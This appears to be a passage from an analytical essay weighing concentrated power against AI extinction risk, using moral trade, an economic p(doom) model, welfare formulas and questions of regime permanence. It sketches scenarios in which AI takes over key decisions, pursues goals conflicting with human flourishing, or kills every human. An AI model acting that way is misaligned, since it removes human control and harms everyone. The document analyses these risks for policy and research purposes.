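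Suppose one group cares only about preserving wild nature on Earth, and another wants to fill distant galaxies with flourishing people. If each controls half of the Earth and half of the galaxies, the first can trade its galaxies for the second's half of the Earth. Both then achieve nearly everything they wanted. If either group had ruled alone, it would have achieved little more, and the other might have achieved nothing.

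Sharing power differs from choosing a dictator by lottery because it makes trade possible. Imagine that 5% of people have the best moral values. If a randomly chosen person becomes dictator, there is a 5% chance that all resources go to the best use. If everyone instead gets an equal share and nobody trades, 5% of resources go to that use. The expected value from this source is 0.05 either way. If trade lets those people achieve half of what they want, the expected value rises to 0.5. The 50% figure is invented, but in this example most of the case for sharing power comes from trade.

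A commenter accepted that moral progress had apparently gone better when power was divided, but doubted that a world with many powerful groups would keep these advantages. The commenter suggested that AI designed to persuade might overwhelm public debate and end whatever process had produced moral progress, and that a sufficiently wise ruler could use AI to create a better process.

The commenter also raised acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict how the other thinks and act to benefit both. A ruler with nobody to bargain with on Earth might in theory cooperate this way with distant civilisations, while a competitive world might make philosophical mistakes that prevented it. MacAskill has elsewhere acknowledged the possibility of acausal trade. The idea is too speculative to affect the comparison much, since nobody has shown that such civilisations exist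 or that anyone could predict them well enough.

Threats are also a problem for moral trade. A group that knows what another group hates most could demand a larger share of resources by threatening to create it. A dictator without rivals would face no such threats. Moral trade therefore raises the value of shared power only if institutions can enforce agreements and discourage blackmail.

### An economic model of extinction risk

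Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. They start with a tree of events. AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes over the most important decisions with probability *p*₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing with probability *p*₃. If they don't, there is still a probability *p*₄ that the AI fails to correct its goals when circumstances change. The probability of doom is

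p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every probability is 50%, the probability of doom is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Setting them at 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives almost the same result, 19.5%. But the chance of the best outcome, in which AI takes over and serves people well, is 6% in the first case and 10.5% in the second. Growiec and Prettner stress that these inputs are illustrations. Their example still shows that two people with the same estimate of doom may expect very different outcomes if doom doesn't happen.

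They measure the welfare from consumption *C* as

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1)/(1 − θ),

where *C* is a multiple of subsistence and θ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, which has no upper limit. If θ is 1.5, it becomes 2(1 − 1/√*C*), which can never exceed 2. At subsistence it is zero, the same value they give to death.

In Growiec and Prettner's main example, θ is 1.5, the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year, and AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With θ at 1, the limit is 45%. With θ at 0.7, the planner should accept any risk short of certainty, because the benefits of growth become infinite. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, based on evidence of how individuals behave, but they warn that a few unusually risk-tolerant leaders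 might decide for everyone.

The 0.28% limit also depends on the level of consumption at which they set welfare to zero. Their results are consistent with present consumption of 47,000 times that level. That number looks like a rich country's annual consumption per person in dollars, which would put zero welfare at one dollar a year. Milanovic and colleagues' subsistence level implies that average American income in 2000 was 78 times subsistence. If welfare were zero at subsistence and present consumption were 78 times higher, the same formula would give a limit of about 7%. At ten times subsistence, it would give about 20%. The larger the multiple, the closer people already are to the maximum of 2, and the less they have to gain from growth.

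Growiec and Prettner don't model human dictators or deliberate misuse of AI, but their welfare formula can give a rough value for a hierarchy in which everyone outside a tiny elite has the same consumption. With θ at 1.5 and a good future worth close to the maximum of 2, *v* is zero for people at subsistence, 0.29 at twice subsistence, and 0.68 at ten times subsistence. By this measure, a ruler who gave everyone ten times subsistence would preserve about two thirds of the future's value, and control would be worth accepting if the risk of extinction exceeded 32%.

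That is almost certainly too generous, because the formula ignores fear, humiliation and imprisonment. It would assign a prisoner who is tortured every day but well fed the same welfare as a free person with the same consumption. Growiec and Prettner also assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, so welfare is never negative. This assumption rules out regimes worse than death, so their results can't be evidence that such regimes are impossible.

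They also discuss how an AI planner's actions would depend on its social goal. A planner that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population with lives barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control to killing. Their version of the average depends only on total consumption, not on how people share it, so a world in which one ruler consumed everything would score as well as an equal one. A planner that counted only the welfare of the worst-off person would score that world at zero if anyone were at subsistence, no matter how rich the rest were.

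### Whether extinction is worth zero

A painful extinction would be worth less than zero. If eight billion people each suffered agony for a month, they would endure about 0.67 billion years of it in total. A future with 100 billion lives of 70 years would contain 7,000 billion years of life, about ten thousand times as much. Even if a year of agony counted a hundred times as much as a good year, counting it would change the comparison by about 1%. The change would be much larger on a person-affecting view that ignores future people.

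What the AI did afterwards could matter more. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that an AI revolution could kill every human without ending the civilisation that humans began. If the AI civilisation is worth *z*, the condition for preferring control becomes

v > 1 − a(1 − z).

With *a* at 50%, control is worth accepting only if *v* is more than 0.5 when *z* is zero, 0.65 when *z* is 0.3, and 0.35 when *z* is −0.3. If *z* is greater than *v*, control isn't worth accepting at any level of risk. Davidson suspects that AI rulers might be better than human ones. If that were also true of an AI that had killed everyone, control would never be worth accepting. But an AI willing to kill everyone seems less likely to have good aims than the AI systems he had in mind.

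MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that animal suffering on farms may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. Counting this suffering lowers the value of human survival while the value of extinction stays at zero, so extinction looks better by comparison. This counts against a free future as well as a hierarchy, unless one of them is more likely to end factory farming.

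### Whether regimes last forever

The value *v* covers the whole future, so it depends on what follows the regime as well as on life under it. Suppose humanity will survive for a million years, and a terrible regime worth −5 a year lasts for the first thousand. If a good future follows, the average value per year is

0.001 × (−5) + 0.999 × 1 = 0.994.

Control would then be worth accepting to avoid an extinction risk of just over 0.6%, even with a thousand years of misery. If the future after the regime falls has only a 50% chance of being good and is otherwise worthless, *v* is about 0.49 and the break-even risk rises to 51%. This pessimistic assumption is reasonable because more than half of past autocracies that collapsed gave way to another autocracy.

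Discounting can reverse the result. At the 3% rate in Growiec and Prettner's main example, the first century contains 95% of the value of a constant stream of welfare, and everything after the first thousand years adds almost nothing. *v* would then be about −5, and no extinction risk would justify the regime. At 0.2%, the lowest rate they consider, *v* would still be about −4.2. Many philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later, but a high rate can also reflect doubt about whether humanity will survive that long.

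According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. One reason it gives is that groups that settled other star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and defenders could put clouds of dust in their way. Whoever controlled the first settlements could then determine how people lived there for as long as anyone did. Some sceptics think instead that every event short of extinction, including a global dictatorship, eventually loses its influence. Anyone who accepts this should worry about extinction far more than about tyranny.

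That route to permanence could leave more than one regime in place. If a tyrant held 20% of the settled systems, each with a value of −1, and free societies held the rest, each with a value of 1, the average value would be 0.6. Dividing space early could therefore limit the damage from one tyranny, but it would also make that tyranny harder to remove.

### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

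Expected value gives a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth −10 million the same weight as a certain outcome worth −10. A modeler can therefore make concentrated control look worse than extinction by assuming a sufficiently bad outcome, however unlikely, or better than extinction by assuming a sufficiently good one, such as a paradise created by an unusually wise dictator. If there is no evidence for either outcome, the result depends on how large a value the modeler assigns to each.

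*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an extreme example, in which goodness has an upper limit but badness does not. Suppose a happy society of 100 billion people is already close to the best possible, while a hell could grow to fill the roughly 10²² star systems within humanity's reach. The expected value of human survival would then be negative if the chance of such a hell were more than one in 10²². *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this result as a reason to doubt the theory of value that implies it.

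Ignoring every probability below some threshold, such as one in 10,000, would avoid the problem, but the answer would then depend on how the modeller described the future. A 1% chance of a cruel regime could disappear from the calculation if the modeller divided it into 200 slightly different regimes, each with a probability of one in 20,000.

A 1% chance of a cruel ruler is also very different from a one in 10²² chance of a universe of torture. People buy insurance against risks well below 1%, and historical dictators provide at least some evidence of how often cruel people gain power. Nothing comparable supports a probability of one in 10²², so a comparison that depends on such a figure is almost no help in deciding which risk a government should reduce. With *q* at 1% and *k* at 100, the mean value of concentrated control is about −0.5, and without the cruel regime it is +0.5. Reporting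 both results lets readers see that the case against control depends on the cruel regime, and decide for themselves whether to accept a *k* of 100.
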